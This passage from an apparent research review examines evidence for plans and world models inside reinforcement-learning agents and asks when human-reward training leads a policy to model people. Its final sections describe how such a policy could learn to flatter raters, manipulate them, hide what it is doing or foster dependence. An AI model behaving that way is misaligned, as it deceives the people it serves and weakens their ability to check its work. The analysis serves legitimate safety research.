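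Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained decoders to predict coming events from the LSTMs' hidden states, such as the destruction of a tower. If an event happens at the next step, the label y is 1, and before that it shrinks by a factor γ for every step:

y now = γ × y at the next step

They set γ at 1 − 1/900. At about 7.5 steps per second, a tower that will fall in 30 seconds gets a label of about 0.78, and one that will fall in 90 seconds gets about 0.47. They trained on slices of play only 34 seconds long, so when an event lay beyond the end of a slice, they used the decoder's own prediction at the slice's end in place of the missing label.

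The decoders often correctly predicted, 30 to 90 seconds in advance, which buildings a team would attack. In one game against the champions, they predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, and the prediction disappeared when an enemy character came to defend the tower. Raiman and colleagues take such results as evidence of planning.

But the decoders also predicted which of the team's own buildings the enemy would destroy, and these predictions kept improving until the end of training. OpenAI Five was not planning to lose its own buildings, so the hidden states must contain information that helps to forecast the game in general. The decoders may have used this same information to predict the team's own attacks. They were also small neural networks rather than linear probes, so they may have done some of the forecasting themselves. Raiman and colleagues report neither a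 comparison with decoders trained on the raw observations nor an intervention, so their results show that the agent has a rich representation of the game state but don't establish that it has a plan.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) ran into the same ambiguity in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where they tried to predict an agent's next five actions. For agents that plan explicitly, such as MuZero, access to the plan made predictions much more accurate. The results were less clear for the DRC and for agents they classed as non-planning. They point out that hidden states could help prediction because they contain a plan, or only because they describe the present situation in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw input.

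In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) had earlier trained agents to play capture the flag from screen pixels and game points. Each agent also learned its own internal reward signal, because points for winning come rarely and late. The researchers found that the agents' activations encode high-level facts about the game. As Raiman and colleagues note, this kind of work used linear classifiers to read off the current state of the game, so it too concerns state representations.

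### Information that steers an agent without being a plan

An intervention can succeed even when the information it changes is not a plan. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

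Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels are active at the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the activations of these channels with ones recorded in a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent more effectively, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

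The agent clearly uses these channels, but they represent the goal's location rather than a route to it, and they mostly repeat what the image of the maze already shows. The network is still relevant to the worry about unintended goals. When the agent walks past the cheese to reach an empty corner, it competently pursues something its trainers did not want, and it can do this whether or not it plans.

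Agents trained by reward seem to learn something simpler when looking ahead doesn't help with the task. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025), Bhalla, Fan and colleagues trained 475 very small Transformers, the type of network used in language models, to sort six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours. Each network got a reward of 1 for completing the sort and lost 0.001 for any other swap.

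Most of the networks that learned the task encoded the order of the numbers in their attention weights, which control how much each number contributes to the output. For six numbers, the weights put about 87% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. In 76 to 77% of their moves, the successful networks swapped the neighbours with the largest difference between their weights. The encoding became more accurate as the embedding dimension (how many values represent each number) increased to about 30, even after the networks had stopped getting better at sorting.

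Despite the paper's title, this is a state representation and a rule for choosing the next move. The researchers did not edit the activations to check whether the networks use it. A plan would not help here, because swapping any two adjacent items that are out of order is always a step in a shortest solution.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best evidence of look-ahead outside Sokoban comes from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, but its training was not model-free. The engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, and during training the network learns to predict the share of visits the search gave each move. If the search spent 700 of 800 visits on a knight move, the network learns to give that move a probability of 87.5%. The network therefore learns to imitate a planner, which is the borderline case that Guez and colleagues raised.

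In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network alone, with search switched off. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025), and the version they used takes only the current position as input. They chose puzzles that the network solves but that are hard to judge without considering later moves. The third move of each solution is the player's second, made after the opponent's reply.

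In one test, the researchers altered the board slightly, so that the network's choice changed but a weaker network's hardly did. They then copied activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square at a time. Copying those for the square where the third move would end had an unusually large effect on whether the network chose the right first move. In another test, they cut a single connection that carries information from that square to the square where the first move ends, which also had a large effect. They could decode the third move with a probe too. The network thus represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one within a single pass.

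In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each of the network's layers into a choice of move. They found 8,648 puzzle positions in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was a different one. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate. When the researchers repeated the three tests on these positions, the look-ahead appeared to work normally, although the causal effects were somewhat smaller.

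In most of these positions, the right move was a sacrifice or another forcing move, but the network usually played something quieter. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe moves, which are right more often in ordinary games. When they changed the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues could not have seen this problem, because they had selected puzzles that the network solves. A plan that affects an agent's choices in one set of situations may not affect them in others, so the Sokoban results from hand-made levels may not hold on other levels either.

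### What the positive cases have in common

Set side by side, the cases differ both in how the agents learned and in what the experiments established:

| Agent | Trained on reward alone? | Strongest evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), Sokoban | Yes | Steering | Plan |
| ResNet, Sokoban | Yes | Steering | Plan, on preliminary evidence |
| DRC(3,3), Mini PacMan | Yes | Probes | Possible plan |
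| Blind navigators | Yes | Maps found in memory | State representation |
| ForageWorld agents | No, also on their own position | Linear decoders | State representation |
| Navigating robot | No, also on the goal's position | Decoders, memory erased | State representation, short plans |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | Non-linear decoders | State representation |
| Capture-the-flag agents | Partly, with learned internal rewards | Decoding of game facts | State representation |
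| Maze network | Yes | Edited activations | State representation of the goal |
| Sorting networks | Yes | Correlations | State representation, one-step rule |
| Leela Chess Zero | No, on search results | Edited activations | Short look-ahead |

Sokoban is the only setting in which researchers have trained an agent on reward alone, decoded its future moves and changed its behaviour by editing them. None of the other cases demonstrates a world model in the strict sense. The agents with the best evidence of planning share several conditions, but experiments have tested few of these separately.

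Experimenters have varied repeated computation the most. Plans appeared in a DRC that ran one layer nine times, in a DRC that ran nine layers once, and in a ResNet that never reuses a layer, so a network doesn't have to repeat the same computation to plan. It may still need enough sequential computation, since each of these networks applies at least nine layers per move and none of the probing experiments used a much shallower one.

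Training time also has a fairly clear effect, at least in Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues saw readable plans develop during the first 50 million moves. Many of the positive cases come from much longer runs, but plans seem to appear early. In OpenAI Five, too, predictions of the team's own objectives were best less than a fifth of the way through training.

All the Sokoban networks in which researchers have found a plan keep separate activations for each square of the board, and so does Leela. Guez and colleagues' LSTM, which had no such layout, solved fewer levels and did not benefit from extra time, but that experiment compared only how well the networks played. OpenAI Five and the ForageWorld agents also lack a spatial layout, and the evidence that they plan is weak. They may not plan, or their plans may be harder to find because researchers cannot probe these networks square by square.

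Variety of levels is another plausible condition. Guez and colleagues varied the number of training levels, but they measured how well the agents generalised and did not look for plans inside them. In the sorting task, the six numbers have only 720 possible orders, few enough to memorise, and the networks learned a one-step rule. But the task differs from Sokoban in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

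The evidence that serious mistakes play a role in whether a plan appears is only correlational. One bad move can ruin a game of Sokoban, Mini PacMan or chess, whereas a bad swap in the sorting task does little harm. A direct test would be to train the same network on a version of Sokoban in which the player can also pull boxes, and so undo a bad push, and see whether the plan still appears.

The cases are also a biased sample, because researchers tend to probe where they expect to find something. Bush and colleagues chose a network that already behaved like a planner, and Mini and colleagues picked a maze network partly because its behavior is easy to interpret. Failed probes are probably also less likely to be published. The number of positive cases is therefore weak evidence of how often training on reward produces a plan. The bias can also run in the other direction, since researchers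 may have missed plans in some agents because nobody tried the right label. To estimate how common implicit planning is, researchers would have to choose the agents, tasks, labels and interventions before looking inside any of the agents.

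## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices alone

Probes and interventions need access to an agent's activations and can find only what the experimenter thought to look for. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *General agents contain world models* by working from an agent's choices. They proved that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy must encode a world model in the strict sense, a prediction of the next state from the current state and action. Their proof includes a procedure for recovering this model, which gives the agent a series of goals and records its first action for each. The result does not depend on the agent's architecture or training method.

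### Which agents the theorem covers

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules must stay the same over time, the agent must see the whole state, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The goal is to recover P, the probability that taking action a in state s leads to a particular next state s′.

The agent must have a goal-conditioned policy, meaning that it receives a goal as part of its input and acts accordingly. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or at any later time. Longer goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative.

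The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

The Sokoban agents don't meet these conditions. A player can never get a box back out of a corner, so some positions can't be reached from others, and the agents had only one goal. The theorem applies to more general agents, which can take on a new goal on request, so it can't be used to determine whether the DRC has a world model.

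### Finding where the choice switches

Suppose that a robot can press a button on an unreliable machine, and that each press starts the machine with probability 0.3. A researcher who doesn't know this number can offer the robot two ways to succeed:

- Press the button now. After that, make ten attempts to start the machine, and have it start at most k times.
- Wait now. After that, make ten attempts, and have it start more than k times.

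The opening action has no effect on the ten attempts. It only reveals which option the robot has picked. Both options depend on the same unknown probability, and the robot can't do anything to make the machine start more or less often, so it should pick the option that is more likely to come true. The chance of exactly r starts in m attempts is

(number of ways to choose r attempts out of m) × P^r × (1 − P)^(m − r)

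which gives these figures for ten attempts:

| k | At most k starts | More than k starts | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Wait |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Wait |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Wait |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Press |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Press |

As the researcher raises k from zero, a perfect robot waits until k reaches 3 and then presses. Dividing 3 by the 10 attempts gives an estimate of 0.3. The estimate won't always be exact, but for a perfect agent the error is at most 1/m, because the switch comes at the median number of starts, which is always within one of the average, m × P.

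A less reliable robot may sometimes pick the worse option, but only when the two have similar chances of success. With a δ of 0.1, the worse option must be at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. No row of the table comes near that, so this robot also switches at 3. With a δ of 0.5, it could pick the worse option at k = 2 or k = 3, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More attempts narrow this range, because the share of successful presses varies less. With 100 attempts, the same robot would have to switch between 28 and 32.

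To recover the whole world model, the researcher repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

### How accurate the recovered model must be

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, because the agent has to get back to the right state and take the action, and then a certain outcome has to follow. With the opening action, m attempts make a goal of depth 2m + 1. In terms of goal depth, the theorem states that the error in the recovered probability is at most

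√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound works out as follows:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Attempts | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 250 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 25 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 501 | 250 | 0.007 |

Increasing the depth tenfold cuts the largest possible error by a factor of about three. Depth can also make up for poor performance. With P at 0.5, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could on goals of depth 501 has an error bound of 0.1, slightly lower than the bound for the much more reliable agent at depth 51. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent able to achieve very long goals must encode an accurate model even if it usually fails at them.

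Rare events are the exception. In the third row, the possible error is twice the probability, so the agent need not distinguish a 1% chance from no chance. An event with a 1% chance has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so even a perfect agent would choose "at most zero times" straight away, and the procedure would estimate the probability as zero. With 250 attempts, a perfect agent would switch at 2, and the estimate would be 0.008. An agent can therefore be competent at fairly long goals and still lack information about rare accidents, which may be what a safety researcher most wants to know about.

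The theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n, but the proof needs only the either-or goals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) put the number of these goals at the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 51, that is still about 100,000 goals.

### Agents that care only about the next step

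At a goal depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. To find out whether this was just a weakness of their proof, Richens and colleagues studied myopic agents, which optimise only the immediate result of their next action. Their second theorem states that even if we know a perfect myopic agent's policy, the probability of any given transition could still be anything from 0 to 1.

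Suppose an agent has to turn on a lamp at once and can flip a left or a right switch. It flips the left one. The left switch might work 90% of the time and the right one 20%, or both might work 30% of the time, or neither might ever work. In the last two cases, the agent had no reason to prefer either switch. Its choice shows that the left switch is at least as good as the right, but not how good either is. The proof uses essentially the same argument. An environment in which every action has the same effect is compatible with any set of choices, whatever that effect is.

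Longer goals avoid the problem because the agent's first action can serve purely to signal which of two predictions about the same transition is more likely. The researcher can then vary k until the two predictions are equally likely. A myopic goal doesn't allow this because the first action has to achieve the goal by itself.

A myopic agent may have a world model, but it doesn't need one to perform well, so good performance is no evidence that it has one. When the reward comes from people's ratings, it therefore matters whether a rating depends on anything beyond the agent's next action.

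### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent chooses at random, the researcher looks for the value of k at which it stops favouring one option. In one of Cifuentes's examples, the true probability is 0.35, there are 20 attempts and δ is 0.2. The agent must favour "more than k" up to k = 5 and "at most k" from k = 8. At k = 6 and k = 7 it may favour either, so the estimate could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

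This version works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin would choose the better of the two options half the time, giving it a δ of at most 0.5 without knowing anything about the transition. The bound is also looser than for an agent that doesn't randomise. With a δ of 0.1 and P at 0.5, it is 0.19 instead of 0.105 for 25 attempts, and 0.046 instead of 0.033 for 250. Cifuentes compares this to randomised algorithms, which can often solve a problem with less understanding of it than a deterministic method requires.

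The extension to hidden states is less useful than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals set no time limit. After its first action, the agent can act at random and will eventually take the right action in the right state as often as the goal requires, without ever noticing. It only has to choose the first action correctly, and for that it needs the transition probability.

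The result also relies on goals stated in terms of the true states, which the agent can't see. If the goals depend only on what the agent observes, an agent can be perfect without encoding the hidden transitions. For example, when every state looks the same, the transition probabilities make no difference to the best policy. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, because random wandering would no longer be good enough. Real agents usually have to work from their observations in limited time, so it remains unclear how much they must encode about what they can't see.

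Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Instead of "at most k times out of m", which covers a huge number of possible sequences, the researcher can offer the agent a choice between an event happening every time and never happening. For the unreliable machine, the robot could choose between one successful start, with a chance of 0.3, and an unbroken run of failures:

| Failures in a row | Chance | Robot chooses |
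|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | Failures |
| 2 | 0.49 | Failures |
| 3 | 0.343 | Failures |
| 4 | 0.240 | One success |

The switch shows that P is less than (1 − P)³ but greater than (1 − P)⁴, so P is between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs of both kinds, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues used a similar shortcut in their own experiment. They randomly generated one environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any given state. They then trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. This table gives the average error for some of the settings:

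| Maximum length setting for the goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

For each agent, they also estimated the greatest goal depth at which its average failure rate was no more than 4%. The error was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of this depth, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error. Every agent failed some goals completely. The theorem guarantees nothing for such agents, because it depends on their worst performance, but the procedure still worked.

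Longer goals made little difference beyond a certain point, while more training continued to help, probably because the procedure recovers what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that the theorem also holds in a subjective form. If an agent does well by the standards of its own world model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is correct.

The experiment is seriously limited as evidence about model-free training because its agents were model-based. They estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with those estimates, which the researchers hid from the recovery procedure. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model that an agent is known to have, but not that training on reward alone produces one.

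### World models from model-free value estimates

Letcher, Richens and colleagues ran the missing test on agents trained without a model. Besides the agent's choices, their method needs the rewards for each goal and the agent's Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a particular action in a particular state and then following the policy.

In a consistent set of Q-values, the value of an action equals the average value of the states it leads to:

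Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [reward in s′ + γ × value of s′]

Ordinary Q-learning gathers experience of the transitions and looks for Q-values that fit this equation. Letcher and colleagues instead fix the Q-values and look for transition probabilities that fit it, a method they call P-learning.

One goal is often not enough to determine the transition probabilities. In a maze, the values for a single goal show how far each square is from that goal, so they don't distinguish two squares at the same distance. Suppose an action can lead to states 1, 2 or 3, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 for the first goal, and the action's Q-value is 0.6. The probabilities could be 0.6, 0 and 0.4, or 0.2, 0.8 and 0, among many others. Now suppose the action has a Q-value of 0.2 for a second goal, for which state 2 is worth 1 and the other states are worth 0. The probability of state 2 must then be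 0.2, and the Q-value for the first goal implies probabilities of 0.5 for state 1 and 0.3 for state 3.

Letcher and colleagues proved how many goals are enough to recover a world model in different kinds of environment. If the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards. If any action might lead to any state at random, the number of goals generally has to match the number of states.

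In practice, the agents needed few goals even in environments with infinitely many states. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the researchers trained agents to bring the fingertip to one of four positions. The Q-values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered world model was only 0.00012. This can happen because Q-learning trains each value to agree with the value of the state that comes next, so the differences between neighbouring values can reflect the transitions even when the values themselves are wrong.

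The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies did almost as well as possible on goals the original agent had not been trained on, including reaching a certain joint speed, even though all the training goals concerned position. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate world models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

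This is good evidence that model-free training can leave a detailed world model in an agent's value estimates, but not that the agent uses the model. The original Reacher agent could not pursue a goal of reaching a certain speed, so a separate program had to recover the model and train a policy on it. It is also hard to say how much of the result is due to the recovery method, P-learning. In MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, one agent trained on position goals and another on speed goals. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different goals can encode similar models, but the shared errors might also come from P-learning.

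The method doesn't apply to agents without Q-values, such as the DRC, or to environments the agent can't fully observe.

### Encoded does not mean used

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning. The theorem also doesn't show that the network stores the model as a separate part that someone could find and edit. "Policy" here means everything the agent would do for every goal, and a researcher has to query the agent thousands of times and do some arithmetic to extract the model.

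An agent could pass the test without ever predicting anything. If it had a table of the correct opening action for every either-or goal and a simple routine for returning to a state and repeating an action, its choices would reveal every transition probability. No agent could store such a table for a large environment, so a compact network that did well would probably have to work out its answers from something like the probabilities themselves. This argument is plausible but isn't part of the theorem, so researchers still need to trace the weights and intervene on activations to find out how an agent makes its decisions.

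The procedure can also miss a world model. An agent might predict the environment well but plan badly, so that its choices don't reflect what it has learned. A probe might still find the information in such an agent.

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They are right that an agent can't be good at many long goals without encoding how its environment works. They also argue that this removes a major reason for using model-free methods, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model. But the theorem doesn't restrict how an agent acquires its model, and the Reacher results suggest that model-free training may be one way.

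### Why a good regulator may have only a trivial model

The idea that success requires a model is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in cybernetics under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

The proof establishes much less than the title states. As Richens and colleagues explain, it shows that under several strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state also has a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator*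 (2025) repeats the complaint about the proof and notes that critics have also objected to the loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem so that it covers all good regulators, but they change what it means to have a model. In their version, an outside observer interprets each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of a certain set of states. This interpretation is valid if the beliefs change consistently with what the regulator does and senses. They prove that a valid interpretation exists whenever a regulator can keep a system within the desired limits.

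Their own example shows how little this may amount to. A doorstop keeps a door open, so it is a good regulator. It has only one internal state, to which the observer can assign the belief that the door is in a position from which it will stay open. This belief is consistent but never changes. A detective who rules out one suspect after another would have a model that changes with the evidence. The theorem applies to both without distinguishing between them.

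Richens and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it requires more of the agent than success at one task, which a doorstop can achieve. If an agent succeeds at thousands of different goals, and some of them depend on whether an event has a 30% or a 40% chance, its choices have to change with that chance. The model recovered from those choices consists of specific probabilities, which can be right or wrong.

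For the same reason, their result differs from classical theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which show that anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if maximising some utility given some set of beliefs. Those beliefs need not be true. One may even be able to assign beliefs and a utility to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

### Good taxi routes from a bad map

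One experiment seems to contradict the theorem. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in their map. The Transformers learned to predict the next direction, not to maximise a reward. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, they usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

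When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' predictions, it looked very little like Manhattan. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' ability to find routes also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to explain how good predictions can coexist with a bad model. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move as long as no column is full. With 1,000 rows, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. A test of whether the program keeps track of the board has to use long sequences of moves that are legal from one position but not from another.

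They built two tests on this idea. If two routes lead to the same intersection, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different intersections, it should recognize which continuations are possible from only one of them. The taxi networks did much worse on these tests than their ordinary accuracy suggested, and so did language models tested on logic puzzles and Othello.

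The two results are compatible because the taxi networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Getting to a single address is a goal of depth 1, for which the theorem gives no bound. In a city, competence at slightly deeper goals would be enough to guarantee an accurate map, because the outcome of each turn is certain. P is then either 0 or 1, so P(1 − P) and the largest possible error are both zero. One such goal would be to go to an intersection, turn east, and arrive either at a particular next intersection or anywhere else. An agent that managed all such goals with any failure rate below 1 would have to encode a perfect map. The taxi networks could not take goals of this kind, but their trouble with detours suggests that they would have failed many of them.

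Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) explain in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* why predicting what happens on the routes people normally take can be much easier than predicting what would happen after any possible action. In their example, an agent can either toss a hidden coin again or leave it alone, and each time it gets an unreliable report of which side is up. If it leaves the coin alone for a long time, the reports add up and the odds of heads can take infinitely many values, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. Suppose instead that the agent always tosses the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice. A model with only five states can then predict everything that will happen to this agent, but not what would happen if it left the coin alone a third time.

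To find out whether an agent has a world model or only knows what usually follows its own actions, researchers have to test it on actions it wouldn't normally take, such as detours. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) goes further by using adversarial sequences, chosen to make a model go wrong. It also warns that probes can make an unsound world model look sound. This happened with the taxi networks, whose activations seemed to encode the right location even though their map was wrong.

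## Which kinds of human-reward training call for a model of the person

The Sokoban agents got their reward from the rules of a game, and during training they learned to form plans and learned parts of a transition model. In human-reward training, the reward comes from people, either directly or through a learned predictor. Whether a policy trained this way should also learn to model those people depends on how far ahead it must look to earn reward, how varied its situations are, and how much it observes of them.

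### Why a model of people might be dangerous

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for putting more work into AI systems that contain no models of people. They use "human model" broadly, so that even a program that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome counts as one.

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly that people could no longer check a system's work independently. Suppose an advanced system designs a city's transit network and the plan looks good to the engineers. The plan probably is good if the system models only transport. But if it also models what engineers approve of, it may have fitted the plan to their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes the test score a worse measure of what the student knows.

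Design mistakes could also do more harm. A system that accidentally pursues the opposite of its intended goal is more dangerous if that goal refers to what people care about than if it refers to solving puzzles. A good psychological model would also help a system hide what it is doing or manipulate people. More speculatively, the two researchers worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might contain something that pursues its own goals, though they think human modelling raises this last risk only slightly.

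They admit that models of people are hard to avoid. It is unclear how to tell a system what people want without one, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Safety may also be a reason to accept such models. People who closely oversee a system's reasoning will probably teach it about themselves, but the oversight may be worth that risk.

Some designers deliberately include a model of the person. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) describes a sales system with a separate tracker that estimates each website visitor's intent. An engineer could remove that tracker, but the Sokoban results suggest that reward could still lead the policy network to encode similar information in its own weights, where it would be much harder to find.

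### The person as part of the environment

To apply the Sokoban results to people, one has to treat the person as part of the environment:

| Sokoban | Conversation with a person |
|---|---|
| Positions of the boxes and the player | The conversation so far, and the person's beliefs, mood and goals |
| The agent sees the whole board | The policy sees only what the person writes or clicks |
| A move | A reply |
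| A push moves a box | A reply changes the person, who then answers |
| Points for boxes on targets | The person's rating |
| A box stuck in a corner | A person who has lost trust and left |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this picture a precise form. They write θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. If s is the visible situation and a the system's action, the environment changes according to

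T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and the person gives the reward

R_θ(s, a, s′).

The second formula describes what a person in a given state of mind will approve of. The first describes, among other things, how an action changes that state of mind. A policy could learn a great deal about approval without learning how its actions change the person's state of mind. For example, it might encode that worried people like reassurance, but not what reassurance does to their worry. Only information about such changes is a world model of the person in the strict sense, while an estimate of the person's present mood is a state representation.

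A small example suggests that a recommender system trained on long-run engagement can sometimes maximise reward without modelling how its users' preferences change, though Carroll and colleagues argue that it "must model implicitly" these changes.

### Flattery, candour and trust

Suppose a person starts out neutral towards a chatbot. A neutral person rates a flattering reply 0.6 and stays neutral. They rate a candid reply 0.5, but with probability p it makes them trusting. A trusting person stays trusting and rates any reply 0.9.

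A policy trained on single replies should always flatter, whatever p is, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Its behaviour therefore contains no information about p. This is the lamp-switch problem, which Richens and colleagues proved arises for myopic agents.

With two turns, the policy should flatter on the last one, since a neutral person prefers it and a trusting person doesn't mind. Only the first reply is in question:

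flattery first = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

candour first = 0.5 + 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 1.1 + 0.3p

Candour is better if p is greater than 1/3, so if the best two-turn policy opens with candour, p must be at least 1/3. We can't tell from that choice whether p is 0.4 or 0.9, so we can't recover a full model of the person from it.

Longer conversations give an observer more information about p. With n turns left, candour is the better choice if p is greater than 1 / (3(n − 1)), so the threshold is 1/6 with three turns left and 1/9 with four. If a policy flatters with two turns left but is candid with three, that implies a p between 1/6 and 1/3. An observer can infer this only if they know the ratings and see the policy in conversations of different lengths, and if the policy has access to the number of turns left.

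The policy doesn't need to represent p. In model-free training, it would try both openings, collect slightly more reward with one of them, and gradually use that one more often. It could learn to be candid at the start and flattering at the end. It wouldn't need to detect whether the person had become trusting, because flattery is best on the last turn either way. If trusting people preferred candour on the last turn too, the policy would have to infer the person's state from their messages. It could then use that state to choose the last reply without predicting how a candid reply affects people.

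The example makes a longer horizon look beneficial, but the arithmetic would be the same if the action labelled "candour" instead made the person dependent on the chatbot, and the longer horizon would still favour it. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, in which changing the story but not the numbers can turn objectionable influence into desirable influence.

### Four kinds of human-reward training

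| Set-up | How far ahead the policy looks | Variety | What it sees of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, scored by a fixed reward model | One reply | Many topics and users | The prompt, but no reaction |
| Comparisons of behaviour clips | Far ahead in the game, not at all for the rater | Many game situations, few raters | Nothing |
| Reward for a whole conversation | Several turns | Many topics, often few simulated people | Every message |
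| Live engagement signals | From one reply to months | Very many real users | Messages or clicks |

The first set-up is the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback. Raters compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy learns to write replies that score well. According to a table in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an episode is often a single step, and there are no state transitions. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) adds that a reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The policy is in the same position as the one-turn flatterer. Training gives it an incentive to learn what people approve of and, since a prompt often shows what its writer believes, to represent that belief and agree with it.

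A reply can still change the rater who reads it. Carroll and colleagues warn that training may lead a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. But the policy only has to learn which replies score well, not how they affect the rater's thinking. Once the reward model is fixed, it scores the replies instead of a person, so they can no longer change the rater.

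Clip comparisons come from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A separate network learned a reward r̂ for each moment so that

chance of preferring clip 1 = exp(Σ r̂ in clip 1) / (exp(Σ r̂ in clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ in clip 2))

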